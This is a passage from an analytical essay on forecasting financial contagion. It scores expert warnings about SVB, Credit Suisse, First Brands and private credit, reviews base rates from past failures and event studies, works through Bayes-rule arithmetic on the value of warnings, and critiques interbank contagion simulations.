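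On Friday 10 March, analysts at Morgan Stanley called SVB's troubles "highly idiosyncratic" and advised against drawing conclusions about other banks. They were wrong about Signature Bank, which lost about a fifth of its deposits within hours that day. On Saturday the investor Bill Ackman predicted that uninsured depositors would leave all but the very largest banks on Monday unless a big bank bought SVB or the government guaranteed its deposits. The government guaranteed deposits at both SVB and Signature on Sunday, so his forecast cannot be tested.

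First Republic, a San Francisco bank for wealthy customers, survived seven weeks longer. It had also lent for long periods at low fixed rates, and about two thirds of its deposits were uninsured. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion there on 16 March to show confidence, but First Republic disclosed in late April that its customers had withdrawn about $100 billion during the quarter. The Federal Reserve's new lending programme helped less than it might have, because it accepted government-backed bonds as collateral and First Republic held mostly mortgages. Regulators seized the bank on 1 May and sold it to JPMorgan. With $229 billion of assets, it was larger than SVB.

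Rising interest rates had weakened all three banks, but it is hard to believe that Signature and First Republic would have failed when they did if SVB had survived. The small questions that Tetlock's method suggests for a bank failure have clear answers here. Two more banks with over $100 billion in assets failed within six months, and the Federal Reserve opened a new emergency lending programme. A forecaster who had given each event a 5% chance on 6 March would have a Brier score of 0.90 on each, close to the worst possible score of 1.

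The most cited estimate of how much further the runs could have gone came from *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, which the finance professors Erica Jiang, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru released the day after the guarantee. They valued every American bank's assets at market prices and found the total about $2 trillion lower than the banks' accounts showed. They then counted the banks that would not have enough left to repay their insured depositors if half of their uninsured depositors withdrew.

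Suppose a bank's assets have fallen in value from 100 to 80, and it has 65 of insured deposits and 32 of uninsured deposits. If half the uninsured depositors withdraw their money, the bank pays out 16 and has 64 left, 1 less than it owes its insured depositors. The professors found almost 190 banks, with combined assets of about $300 billion, that would fall short in this way if half their uninsured depositors left.

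Five American banks failed in 2023, two of them tiny and for unrelated reasons. It would be unfair to count the estimate as 187 false alarms, because the professors calculated what a widespread run would do and did not predict one. The guarantee and the emergency loans also made such a run less likely. There is better evidence on whether the estimate picked out the right banks, and there it did worse. SVB, Signature and First Republic together had more than $500 billion of assets, so a list totalling $300 billion must have missed at least one of them. The test measures whether insured depositors would be repaid, so a bank with very few of them can pass easily and still be destroyed by a run. The paper did identify SVB's unusual weakness, its heavy reliance on uninsured money, which only about 1% of banks exceeded.

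After JPMorgan bought First Republic on 1 May 2023, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that "this part of the crisis is over". Shares in PacWest, another Californian lender, halved that week, and PacWest agreed to a merger in July, but no other large American bank failed that year. Dimon's forecast was correct, though as First Republic's buyer, his bank had an interest in calm.

### Credit Suisse, 2023

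Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had suffered years of scandals and losses, and clients had withdrawn about 110 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of 2022. On 15 March 2023, when investors were already nervous about banks, Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out investing more. The share price fell by as much as 30% that day.

That evening the Swiss central bank and the financial regulator said that the American turmoil posed no direct risk of contagion to Swiss banks and that Credit Suisse met its capital and cash requirements. The central bank also offered to lend to Credit Suisse. Four days later, the government announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The state promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses, and the central bank made much larger loans available. The government used emergency powers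 to bypass shareholder votes, a requirement that had stopped Barclays from buying Lehman.

The officials' narrow reassurance on 15 March that there was "no direct contagion" from America is defensible, because Credit Suisse's weaknesses were its own and depositors had been leaving for months. But it was badly wrong as a guide to whether the bank would survive the week.

When he announced the sale, the Swiss president, Alain Berset, said that an uncontrolled collapse would have had incalculable consequences for the country and the international financial system. Like the forecasts of 1984 and 1998, this one is untestable. It also covers only a chaotic bankruptcy, though Swiss and foreign regulators had prepared another alternative to the sale. They had planned to wind up the bank by turning some of its bonds into shares, which would have given it new capital. The Financial Stability Board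 (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, reviewed the case that October and treated the plan as workable. Swiss officials had feared that using it in such unsettled markets would itself start a crisis.

The rescue caused some harm too. The regulator wiped out 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds while shareholders still received something, although bondholders normally rank ahead of them. Prices of similar bonds at other banks dropped on Monday, until regulators in the European Union and Britain said they would keep to the usual order.

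Shares in Deutsche Bank, Germany's largest bank, fell by as much as 14% on Friday 24 March 2023. Stuart Graham of Autonomous Research, a firm that analyses banks, wrote that Deutsche was "NOT the next Credit Suisse", because it was profitable and had no comparable problems. Deutsche did not fail or need a rescue. Graham's forecast was one of the better ones in this period because it named a firm and gave reasons that anyone could check, although the sale of Credit Suisse had made it a safer forecast to make.

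### First Brands and Tricolor, 2025

Tricolor, a Texas car dealer that lent to buyers with poor credit, went bankrupt on 10 September 2025. First Brands, an Ohio maker of car parts, followed on 28 September with more than $10 billion of liabilities, and nobody rescued either company. Prosecutors later charged First Brands' executives with a fraud that involved $2.3 billion of invented customer debts, according to Bawa (2026), in *First Brands $2.3B Fraud (2025)*.

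JPMorgan wrote off $170 million on Tricolor. On 14 October Dimon told investors, "When you see one cockroach, there are probably more," according to Fox Business's *Jamie Dimon warns of 'cockroaches' in US economy as credit concerns grow*. Many listeners took this as a warning about private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than by banks or through public bond markets. The same day, Marc Lipschultz, co-head of the private lender Blue Owl, said that linking private credit to the Tricolor and First Brands bankruptcies was an "odd kind of fear-mongering". He said, "We're not seeing rising defaults," according to Bloomberg's *Blue Owl Chief Points to Bank Loans for Dimon Cockroach Warning* (2025). A week later Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, spoke of "alarm bells". The lenders quoted in Alternative Credit Investor's *'Cockroach' fears overblown after Tricolor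 and First Brands fallout* (2025) thought the worry excessive.

More bad loans, the "cockroaches" Dimon had predicted, appeared almost at once. On 16 October two regional banks, Zions and Western Alliance, disclosed trouble with loans tied to alleged fraud, and their shares fell by more than 10%. 9fin's *Year of the cockroach* describes several more bad loans that surfaced in 2025. But his forecast was easy to fulfil, because some loans go bad in any month and he gave neither a number nor a date. A harder test is whether defaults in private credit rose.

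By August 2026, defaults at four of the biggest private lenders, including Blue Owl, were the worst since 2021 (Randall, 2026, *Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges*). In October 2025 Lipschultz had described only the conditions at the time, but anyone who relied on his description for a year was misled. Wider measures give different results. The rating agency Fitch's default rate reached a record in September, according to Bangkokbiznews' *Private Credit 'เบี้ยวหนี้' ทำสถิติใหม่ ผิดนัดชำระในสหรัฐพุ่งแตะ 6.3%* (2026). The investment bank Houlihan Lokey also counts borrowers that have broken a covenant, a condition of the loan such as a limit on debt, even if they are still paying (Noto, 2026, *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress*). The law firm Proskauer (2026) tracks 746 loans. Swedroe's *Private Credit Q3 2026 Performance Review* uses an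 index of about 23,000 loans and looks at those on which lenders no longer expect to collect interest.

| Measure of trouble in US private credit | Latest figure, 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fitch's default rate | 6.3% | Record high |
| Houlihan Lokey, by number of borrowers | 3.7% | Up from 2.5% in one quarter |
| Houlihan Lokey, by value of loans | 1.5% | Up from 0.8% in one quarter |
| Proskauer's default index | 2.41% | Down from 2.51% in one quarter, though defaults over twelve months rose |
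| Loans not earning interest, in Swedroe's index | 1.9% | Up from 1.8%, but below the long-run average of 2.1% |

About 98% of the rise in Houlihan Lokey's figure came from broken covenants. One of the firm's managing directors told Noto that these breaches often end with the lender changing the loan's terms and losing nothing. Losses in Swedroe's index were 0.7% over the year, below the usual 1.0%, though the index relies on lenders' own valuations of their loans. It seems that more borrowers are struggling but lenders have not yet lost much.

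Little of this looks like contagion from First Brands. Houlihan Lokey found the highest default rates among healthcare companies that had borrowed heavily to buy competitors and then faced higher interest costs. Software companies suffered because investors feared that AI would take their customers. These borrowers would have been in trouble even if First Brands had been honest.

Fear of similar losses spread more clearly. Investors pulled over $7 billion from some of the largest private credit funds in late 2025, although banks and asset-backed debt had provided most of the money for First Brands and Tricolor, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τα μεγαλύτερα private credit funds απέσυραν πάνω από 7 δισ* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. In the first quarter of 2026, withdrawals from the main type of private credit fund open to individuals exceeded new money for the first time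 since such funds began, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Most managers limited withdrawals to 5% of a fund's value per quarter. Listed private credit firms lost $132 billion of market value between the start of the year and early June, according to a Reuters calculation cited in *Banks Should Reassess Warehouse Lines Amid Credit Stress* (Orszula, Tomczyk and Dreyer, 2026). Falling interest rates and the worries about software also drove investors away, so the two bankruptcies explain only part of the retreat.

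Withdrawal limits slow a run on a private credit fund. If every investor asked to leave and the fund paid out 5% of what remained each quarter, about half the money would still be there after three years. Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, lost a quarter of its deposits in a day. A private credit fund is therefore unlikely to collapse over a weekend, and a forecast about one needs a deadline measured in years.

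Forecasts have been calm so far. In March 2026 Continuum Economics' *U.S. Private Credit* (2026) called the trouble a sectoral issue that American banks had enough capital to withstand. In May the Federal Reserve judged that the risks from withdrawals "appear limited and manageable", but warned that riskier borrowers might find credit scarcer. There is some evidence that credit has tightened. DLA Piper's *Private Credit Pulse* (2026) estimates that private lenders made 28% fewer loans by value in the third quarter than a year earlier, and Goodwin's *Debt Download* (2026) reports that they were charging the widest margins since late 2024. However, interest rates were rising at the time, which would discourage borrowing anyway. Investors are still putting money into the sector, and funds that lend directly to companies raised 35% more in the first nine months of 2026 than a year before.

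Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said on 1 October that private credit did not seem to add to the risks facing the financial system for now, but that officials needed to know more about it (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). Four days later, DiMauro (2026) reported in *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* that the Federal Reserve was asking Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks how they value such loans. The FSB had concluded in May that the sector had never been through a long downturn (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Private Credit*). No panic had occurred by early December 2026. The BIS allows twelve quarters for a crisis to follow a warning, so a warning from October 2025 could not be counted as a false alarm until late 2028.

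### One episode, several verdicts

In each of these five cases, the forecast's accuracy depends on whether it was about similar firms or the whole financial system, so the table scores the two predictions separately.

| | "Similar firms will fail too" | "There will be a general panic" |
|---|---|---|
| Evergrande | Correct, though a common shock explains much of it | False alarm abroad, untestable in China |
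| FTX | Correct within crypto | False alarm |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Correct, despite the rescue | Untestable |
| Credit Suisse | No other large European bank failed, but untestable | Untestable |
| First Brands and Tricolor | Correct about more bad loans, with little sign that these two failures caused them | None by December 2026, still open |

The accuracy of reassurances also depends on their scope. Cunliffe limited his to the financial system and was right, whereas Morgan Stanley's analysts extended theirs to other banks and were wrong within days. "Not another Lehman" is a particularly weak reassurance, since a failure can do great damage without matching Lehman's. It was true of Evergrande, yet Chinese developers kept defaulting for two more years.

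The right-hand column contains two clear false alarms and no correct warning, but this doesn't show that warnings of panic are usually wrong. Officials intervened most forcefully in the two cases where a panic seemed closest. The five episodes are also not a fair sample of failures or of forecasts, because they were included only if people argued about them at the time. Archegos, an American investment firm, collapsed in March 2021 and cost banks about $10 billion, more than half of it at Credit Suisse. Few people called it a Lehman moment, and it seldom appears in lists of warnings that proved right or wrong.

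The forecasts are also a selected sample, because newspapers quote the most striking warnings and people remember the few that came true. In 2018, on the tenth anniversary of Lehman's bankruptcy, GlobalCapital's *Nothing touted as 'the next Lehman Brothers'* collected the candidates that commentators were proposing for the next crisis, including Deutsche Bank, Italian government bonds, Chinese bad loans, peer-to-peer lenders and risky company debt. None of them set off a worldwide panic in the following years, and the severe market panic of March 2020 began with a pandemic, which was not on the list. The article observes that the rewards for predicting a crisis far outweigh the punishment for predicting one that never comes.

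GlobalCapital also argued that crises start when investors suddenly distrust something they had treated as safe, rather than when a well-known risk goes bad. SVB fits that description reasonably well, since its bonds had government backing and its customers thought of their deposits as cash. Evergrande's debts, by contrast, had worried investors for years. Two cases can't establish the rule, and anyone choosing examples in hindsight could find others that break it. A fairer test would start with every large failure in some period, including those nobody compared with Lehman, and count how many spread.

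## How often do failures spread?

Nobody has counted every large failure and what followed it, so a forecaster has to piece together a base rate. A few well-known firms failed without a rescue or a panic. Studies of share prices and court filings cover several hundred smaller bankruptcies, and newspaper archives cover thousands of runs on American banks before deposit insurance began. In most of this evidence, a failure hurts other firms a little and rarely causes them to fail, but the firms whose collapse officials feared most are missing from it.

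### Drexel, Barings and Penn Central

Drexel Burnham Lambert was the investment bank that built the American market for junk bonds, the high-interest debts of risky companies. In 1989 it pleaded guilty to securities fraud and agreed to pay $650 million. By then junk bond prices were falling, because more of the companies that issued them were defaulting and a new law forced savings banks to sell theirs. Drexel struggled to renew its short-term debt. Its executives asked regulators for help, got none, and filed for bankruptcy on 13 February 1990.

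Many on Wall Street feared that the junk bond market would collapse without Drexel, its main dealer, and Drexel's trading partners feared that they would hand over securities to its subsidiaries and never be paid. As Helwege recounts, the winding-up went fairly smoothly. Customers' accounts moved to another broker within days, and other dealers took over Drexel's trading in more than 200 shares. The New York Fed helped close out derivatives with a face value of $30 billion. Drexel's junk bonds stayed with the bankrupt parent company for more than a year, so nobody had to sell them in a hurry.

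Junk bonds lost money over 1990, and First Executive, a Californian insurer that had bought many of them from Drexel, collapsed in 1991. Junk bond prices had started falling before Drexel failed, so most of these losses seem to reflect a common shock. No panic followed Drexel's failure, and the regulators who refused to help the firm had judged the danger correctly.

Barings was Britain's oldest merchant bank. Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, hid losses on Japanese share futures that eventually reached £827 million, more than the bank's capital. Over the last weekend of February 1995, the Bank of England asked other banks to put money into Barings. They declined because nobody could cap the losses on Leeson's open contracts, and the Bank of England would not use public money for a rescue. Traders expected a forced sale of the contracts, and Japanese shares fell almost 4% on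 the Monday. Some futures brokers feared that the Singapore exchange would use their deposits to cover Barings' losses, until the authorities there reassured them.

Kenneth Clarke, Britain's finance minister, told Parliament that the problem looked unique to Barings, and he was right. The Dutch bank ING bought Barings for £1 about a week later and took on its debts. Most creditors therefore lost nothing, which makes the case weaker evidence than Drexel. Helwege also points out that the public blamed both failures mainly on crime, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a firm fails because of a bet that many others have made.

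The railway company Penn Central filed for bankruptcy on 21 June 1970, the largest American bankruptcy up to that time. It had about $82 million of commercial paper outstanding, which is short-term debt that companies sell to investors without collateral. The Nixon administration had tried to arrange a $200 million loan guarantee but gave up when Congress objected. Officials then feared that investors would stop buying other companies' paper and that sound companies would run out of cash.

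The Federal Reserve told banks that they could borrow from it to lend to companies that could not renew their commercial paper. It also lifted the ceiling on the interest that banks could pay on large short-term deposits, which helped them attract the money that investors were pulling out of commercial paper. Commercial paper outstanding still shrank by about $3 billion in three weeks. This decline supports the officials' fear that investors would pull back. Penn Central itself got no rescue, but the companies most likely to suffer from its failure got help. No one can test whether a panic would have followed without the Federal Reserve's lending.

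Some large failures raise no fear of contagion. Finova, which lent to mid-sized companies, went bankrupt in March 2001 owing more than $11 billion. According to Helwege, no federal regulator voiced concern about the effect on other firms. The largest loan to Finova, $295 million, came from Bank of America, which could easily absorb the loss. Eight years later Finova was still selling off its assets. Lists of feared failures leave out cases like Finova and Archegos.

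Of five financial firms that failed without a rescue (Drexel, Barings, Finova, FTX and Lehman), only Lehman set off a general panic. That gives a rate of 20%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. Adding or removing a single firm would also change the rate noticeably.

### What rivals and lenders lose

Studies with larger samples measure smaller effects. Most of them use the event-study method, which Dumontaux and Pop applied to Lehman's bankruptcy. Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If they fall 2% on a day when the market falls 1%, the market explains 1.2 percentage points of the fall and the other 0.8 are unexplained.

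Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, applied this method to American bankruptcies between 1970 and 1989. An announcement cut the combined value of the bankrupt firm's competitors by 1% on average. The fall was larger in heavily indebted industries and in those where the bankrupt firm's shares had usually moved with its competitors'.

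Competitors can also gain, because they may pick up the failed firm's customers. Cheng and McDonald found in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements* that airlines' shares rose when another airline went bankrupt, while railways' shares fell when another railway did. Lenders also charge companies more for loans taken out or renegotiated within the two years around a competitor's bankruptcy, according to *Industry contagion in loan spreads*. The effect is strongest in the middle of a wave of bankruptcies and weaker in industries with only a few large firms.

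None of this evidence separates contagion from a common shock, since a competitor's shares may fall only because the bankruptcy revealed that customers were leaving the whole industry.

Losses to creditors are easier to attribute because bankrupt firms must give the court a list of their largest unsecured creditors. *Credit Contagion from Counterparty Risk* (Jorion and Zhang, 2008) used these lists to study 251 American bankruptcies, mostly of non-financial firms, and their publicly traded creditors. The average claim was only $11.5 million, about 0.3% of the creditor's market value, but over eleven days the creditors' shares fell 1.9 percentage points more than those of other firms in their industry. Much of the difference probably reflects future sales that suppliers expected to lose.

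Helwege and Zhang (2014), in *Financial Firm Bankruptcy and Contagion*, did the same for financial firms. They also studied 149 financial firms whose shares had slumped over three years, whether or not the firms went bankrupt, and measured the effect on competitors on the worst day of each firm's slump.

| Study | Failures | Who lost | Average fall in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and Stulz | Bankruptcies, 1970–1989 | Competitors | 1% |
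| Jorion and Zhang | 251 bankruptcies, 1999–2005 | Non-financial creditors, mostly suppliers | 2.3% over 11 days |
| | | Financial creditors | 0.3% over 11 days, not statistically significant |
| Helwege and Zhang | Bankruptcies of financial firms, 1980–2010 | Creditors | 1.1% over 5 days |
| | 149 financial firms in distress, 1980–2010 | All competitors | 1.2% over 5 days |
| | | Competitors in the same state that were also in real estate | 4.5% over 5 days |

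The average loss understates the harm to the worst-hit firms. Jorion and Zhang found six suppliers that had relied on a customer that went bankrupt for more than a tenth of their sales. Their shares fell by 23% over eleven days and by 53% over seventy.

A fall in share price is also much less serious than a failure, so Jorion and Zhang followed 461 non-financial creditors that had a credit rating. Within two years, 12 (2.6%) left the stock exchange in financial distress. The rate among similar firms that had not lent to a bankrupt one was 0.56%, which implies about nine extra failures among the creditors. Some of these firms may have been in trouble for the same reasons as their bankrupt customers. One financial creditor also left the exchange, and news reports explicitly linked only one of the 13 cases to the earlier bankruptcy. Helwege counts 22 failures in the whole sample and found no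 case in which one of them brought down a third firm.

Helwege and Zhang looked for chains of failures among financial firms. They identified 287 publicly traded creditors of 90 troubled firms, and 21 of them later failed or came close to it. Nineteen of the 21 had been creditors of either Lehman or American Home Mortgage, a lender that failed in 2007. On average, the second firm got into trouble 14 months after the first, too late for an unpaid debt to be the obvious cause. Lehman was a creditor of American Home Mortgage, but for only about $84 million, and it survived another year. Helwege and Zhang found no chain of three firms.

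Their test covers unpaid debts between companies with traded shares, so it misses both the collapse of the Reserve Primary Fund, which they acknowledge was a direct result of Lehman's bankruptcy, and the run on other money funds that followed. A study can correctly find that Lehman caused no chain of bankruptcies among its listed creditors even though a panic broke out that week. Jorion and Zhang (2009) attribute the sudden worsening of the crisis after Lehman to financial firms' fear that their trading partners would default, a fear that could do great damage even if few of them did.

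Weak links between firms can also matter more in bad years than the averages suggest. Jorion and Zhang simulated 100 firms, each with a 1% chance of defaulting within a year, whose financial health was partly correlated. With no debts between the firms, defaults reached 23 in only one year in 10,000. When each default raised the risk at three creditors from 1% to 1.5%, the average rose only from 1.00 to 1.05 defaults a year, but the one-in-10,000 figure rose to 29. With ten creditors per firm, it rose to 65. These results depend on the assumed links, but they fit Gai and Kapadia's warning against relying on long records of contained failures.

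### Do runs bring down sound banks?

In a 1994 review of research on bank contagion, Kaufman accepted that trouble spreads faster among banks than among other companies, but found little evidence that it causes more failures or costs creditors more. He used a broad definition of contagion, according to *Inter-Industry contagion and the competitive effects of financial distress announcements* (2002).

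In a 1997 paper, the economists Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason studied Chicago, where depositors ran on many banks in June 1932. They compared banks that failed during the panic, banks that failed at other times and banks that survived. Those that failed in the panic resembled the other failures and differed from the survivors. Their weakness was visible at least six months earlier, in their share prices and the interest they had to pay. Calomiris and Mason concluded that a shared fall in asset values brought down the weakest banks, and that cooperation among the sound banks probably helped them survive. Even this case doesn't show what would have happened without a rescue, because a $90 million government loan kept Central Republic, one of the city's largest banks, open through the worst of the panic.

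Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Failing Banks*, extended the question to about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, of which more than 5,000 failed. For failures before federal deposit insurance, they asked whether the bank could have repaid its debts without a run. Receivers recovered on average only 52% of the stated value of a failed bank's assets. Suppose a bank had assets with a stated value of 100 and debts of 85, and the receiver collected 52. Even if the failure had destroyed a fifth of the assets' value, they would have been worth only 65 while the bank was open, so it was already insolvent. If the receiver had collected 75, the assets would have been worth about 94 under the same assumption, and the run could have caused a solvent bank to fail.

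On this reasoning, runs on solvent banks explain less than 8% of the failures if failure destroys no value, and 22% if it destroys a fifth. Contagion could explain a larger share than either figure, because the calculation counts a bank as insolvent even if other banks' fire sales made it so by pushing down the price of its assets.

*Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) used language models to search historical newspapers and identified 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. The bank survived in 2,074 of them, or 52%. The true share may be higher, because newspapers probably missed some small runs that banks survived. Among national banks, for which good financial records exist, the weakest tenth failed in 59% of runs, while the strongest tenth seldom failed. The objection about fire sales applies less to this result, because the paper measured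 strength using accounts filed before the run.

Newspapers blamed 53 of the runs on false rumours or confusion. Only 11% of these ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. Runs were less likely than others to end in failure if they followed runs on other banks in the same city, and more likely if they followed a rise in local business failures. So fear did spread from bank to bank, but it mostly caused failures at banks that had losses of their own.

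At banks that survived a run, deposits and loans shrank on average by about 7% of the bank's earlier assets, and the effect lasted more than four years. For the strongest banks, the effect was small and statistically insignificant.

These banks also had defences that modern banks may lack. In 28% of the runs that banks survived, the bank closed temporarily. Other banks sometimes lent it cash or had its books examined to reassure depositors. The run on Silicon Valley Bank left little time for such measures.

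### The missing failures

The biggest gap in these samples is the firms that governments rescued. The median bankrupt firm in the financial sample had assets of about $1.1 billion, according to Helwege and Zhang's slides, whereas Continental Illinois had $40 billion when the government rescued it in 1984. Correia and colleagues argue that deposit insurance and emergency lending prevent many bank failures that runs would otherwise cause, so modern records contain mostly banks that were failing anyway.

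Congress obtained a list of the firms AIG owed money to, and Helwege and Zhang found that some of these debts were as large as 27% of the creditor's market value. None would have bankrupted a creditor by itself. But over the five days around AIG's collapse, the creditors' shares fell by about 13 percentage points more than overall market movements predicted. They then rose by about 9% on each of the two days after the rescue. Investors seem to have thought the rescue was worth a great deal to the creditors. The size of the rebound is unreliable evidence of this, though, because in the same week the government also proposed to buy banks' bad assets and banned short selling of financial shares.

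The firms missing from the samples were probably more dangerous than those included, so the samples' base rate is likely too low for the largest firms, though nobody can say by how much.

Finding no cascades also does not show that the risk is negligible. If each of 90 failures independently had a 3% chance of starting a chain of bankruptcies, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing none. The sample can therefore rule out a rate of 10% for firms of this kind, but not 2% or 3%. A 2% chance per failure would be a serious risk if the result could be a crisis like the one in 2008.

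### How much is a warning worth?

When panics are rare, even well-informed warnings are usually false alarms. Suppose that 1 large failure in 10 starts a panic. Experts warn before 80% of the panics, but they also warn before 40% of the failures that stay contained. These rates are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Out of 100 failures, the outcomes would be:

| | Panic follows | Failure stays contained | Total |
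|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts warn** | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| **Experts don't warn** | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Only 8 of the 44 warnings are followed by a panic. The experts are right 62 times out of 100, whereas someone who always predicted containment would be right 90 times. Their forecasts are still informative, because the chance of a panic is about 18% after a warning and about 4% without one, compared with 10% overall.

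The general formula, a form of Bayes' rule, is:

chance that a warning comes true = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose 10% of failures lead to a panic, and experts warn about 80% of those failures and 40% of the contained ones. Then about 18% of the failures they warn about lead to a panic (0.08 / 0.44).

Experts would gain more by learning to recognise failures that will stay contained than by catching more panics, because contained failures outnumber panics 90 to 10. If experts warned before all ten panics instead of eight, and still before 36 contained failures, the share of their warnings that came true would rise only from 18% to 22%. If they still caught eight panics but cut their false alarms from 36 to 9, it would rise to 47%.

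The base rate matters just as much, and it probably changes with the state of the financial system. In the newspaper study, 0.23% of national banks suffered a run in an ordinary year and 1.42% in a crisis year, about six times as many. Historians label crisis years only afterwards, so a forecaster can't look up which rate applies. If a large failure had a 2% chance of starting a panic in calm times and a 30% chance in fragile ones, the same experts' warnings would come true 4% of the time when the system was calm and 46% when it was fragile.

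Officials may reasonably act on a warning that will probably prove false. If a panic would cost ten times as much as a rescue that was certain to prevent it, the rescue would be worth its cost whenever the chance of a panic exceeded 10%. A rescue would therefore be justified under the 18% warning but not the 4% warning, though this calculation leaves out the extra risks that other firms take once they expect to be rescued.

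## Do models and market prices forecast contagion better than experts?

Models and market prices have outperformed experts mainly at identifying which firms would suffer most in a crisis. They are much worse at forecasting when a crisis will come. There is little evidence that they can forecast how far one firm's failure will spread, and the simulations economists built for that purpose would probably have missed the panic after Lehman's failure.

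### Simulating a chain of unpaid debts

Economists at central banks turned to simulation because real cases of contagion are scarce. Upper (2011), in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, reviewed more than 15 simulation studies and knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on loans to other banks. However, almost three quarters of the 104 bank failures in one earlier sample involved a bailout, so government intervention may explain why there were no known cases.

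A typical simulation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each bank has lent to every other bank.
2. Assume that one bank fails and that its lenders lose a fixed share of their loans, such as 40%.
3. Count any lender whose loss exceeds its capital as failed too.
4. Add up each surviving bank's losses on all the failed banks and check again, until a round produces no new failures.

Suppose a bank with capital of 10 has lent 20 to the first bank to fail and 20 to another bank. At a loss rate of 40%, it loses 8 and survives the first round. If the other bank then fails, the lender has lost 16 in total and fails in the second round.

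Furfine (1999), in *Interbank Exposures*, identified overnight loans between banks from American payment records for February and March 1998. If one bank paid another $10 million on a Tuesday and got back $10,001,527.78 on Wednesday, the payments were almost certainly an overnight loan at 5.5%. He traced the loans among 719 banks, which held over 70% of American commercial banks' assets, and then simulated the failure of the biggest borrowers. He tried loss rates of 40%, typical of earlier American bank failures, and 5%, close to the eventual loss at Continental Illinois.

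| Share of loans lost | Biggest borrower fails | Two biggest borrowers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No other bank fails | At most one small bank fails |
| 40% | Two to six other banks fail, with up to 0.8% of all banking assets | Other banks with up to 0.8% of assets fail |
| 100% | Up to 21 other banks fail, with just under 3.5% of assets | Up to 31 other banks fail, with 4% of assets |

Furfine concluded that the risk of contagion was economically small, but the results depend heavily on the assumed loss rate. When the two biggest borrowers failed together, raising the rate from 40% to 45% increased the assets of the other failing banks from at most $34 billion to as much as $127 billion. On the day a bank fails, nobody knows what the loss rate will be. The creditors of Herstatt, a German bank that collapsed in 1974, had recovered 72% of their money by 1999, far more than they first expected.

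Furfine's data also covered only about 14% of what American banks reported being owed by other financial firms, and he described his results as a lower bound. Studies with broader data found more contagion. According to Upper, the worst cases in these studies destroyed 16% of banking assets in Britain and Italy and 20% in Belgium. A German study put the figure at about three quarters when it ignored the guarantees that protected many German banks, and at 15% when it included them.

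Two studies of Sweden show how much a study's design affects its estimate of contagion. One found that none of the four largest banks would fail after the collapse of a major borrower. The other allowed for shocks that hit several banks together and, assuming a loss rate of 40%, found contagion in about half the cases in which one of the four failed.

### Working without a map of the debts

Few countries have full records of who has lent to whom. Among 100 banks there are 9,900 possible lending relationships, but balance sheets give only 200 figures, which are each bank's total lending and total borrowing. Many researchers fill the gap by assuming that every bank spreads its loans as evenly as possible, but real banks lend to only a few others, and small banks often deal only with large ones.

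This assumption makes the network denser than it really is. Contagion tends to be rarer but wider in dense networks, so Upper expects the assumption to understate the chance of contagion and overstate the damage. Comparisons with actual lending records in Italy and Belgium broadly support this, though a Dutch comparison found that the assumption simply understated contagion.

Young and Glasserman (2014), in *How likely is contagion in financial networks?*, calculated limits on contagion without a full map of the network. They used each firm's size, its debts relative to its capital, and its financial connectivity, the share of its debts owed to other financial firms.

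An example shows the reasoning behind one such limit. Suppose a bank has capital of 5, has invested 100 outside the financial system and owes 20% of its debts to other financial firms. If it lost the whole 100, its capital would absorb 5 and its creditors would lose the other 95. Financial firms would bear a fifth of that, or 19. Unpaid debts alone can't make every firm in a group fail if the group's combined capital is more than 19, however the firms are linked.

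The first version of *How likely is contagion in financial networks?* also called contagion "weak" if a group of firms was no more likely to fail through another firm's default than through separate losses of their own. Young and Glasserman found that spillovers matter most when firms differ greatly in size and the first to fail is heavily indebted and owes a lot to other financial firms. They also warned that bankruptcy costs, falling asset values and lost confidence can magnify a shock well beyond these limits.

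### Why the simulations missed 2008

In August 2007, the month lending between banks first seized up, the BIS published *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, an early version of Upper's review. It concluded that chains of bank failures were unlikely but could not be ruled out. Taken literally, that forecast held up fairly well. No major institution failed because of its direct losses on Lehman, though large rescues may explain why.

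The forecast was a poor guide to the panic. In the final version of his paper, Upper asked whether an up-to-date simulation would have predicted the shockwaves from Lehman's bankruptcy, and answered "probably no". The simulated banks do nothing while their borrowers get into trouble, but real lenders pull out.

In Jeannette Müller's simulation of Swiss banks, all the banks called in their loans to one another at once. Banks with almost 90% of the system's assets ran out of cash, while banks with just under 5% became insolvent. A forecaster who counted only insolvent banks would have missed nearly all of the distress.

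Most studies also began with the unexpected failure of a single bank, though most banking crises follow a shock to many banks at once. In simulations of Austrian banks that included common shocks, contagion was rare but became much more likely once such a shock had weakened the banks. No simulation included money market funds, where the run after Lehman's failure began. Upper doubted that any researcher would have thought to add them without hindsight.

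Simulations may be more useful for finding dangerous banks than for predicting crises. In Upper's work on German data, every method he used identified some of the same banks as possible sources of contagion. A Mexican study found that some small banks could bring down others, which a ranking by size would have missed. *Financial Interlinkages and Risk of Contagion in the Finnish Interbank Market* (Toivanen, 2009) tested a simulation on Finland's banking crisis of the early 1990s, and it correctly identified the banks that had the most trouble. That is encouraging, but Toivanen ran the test more than a decade after the crisis.

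### CoVaR and SRISK

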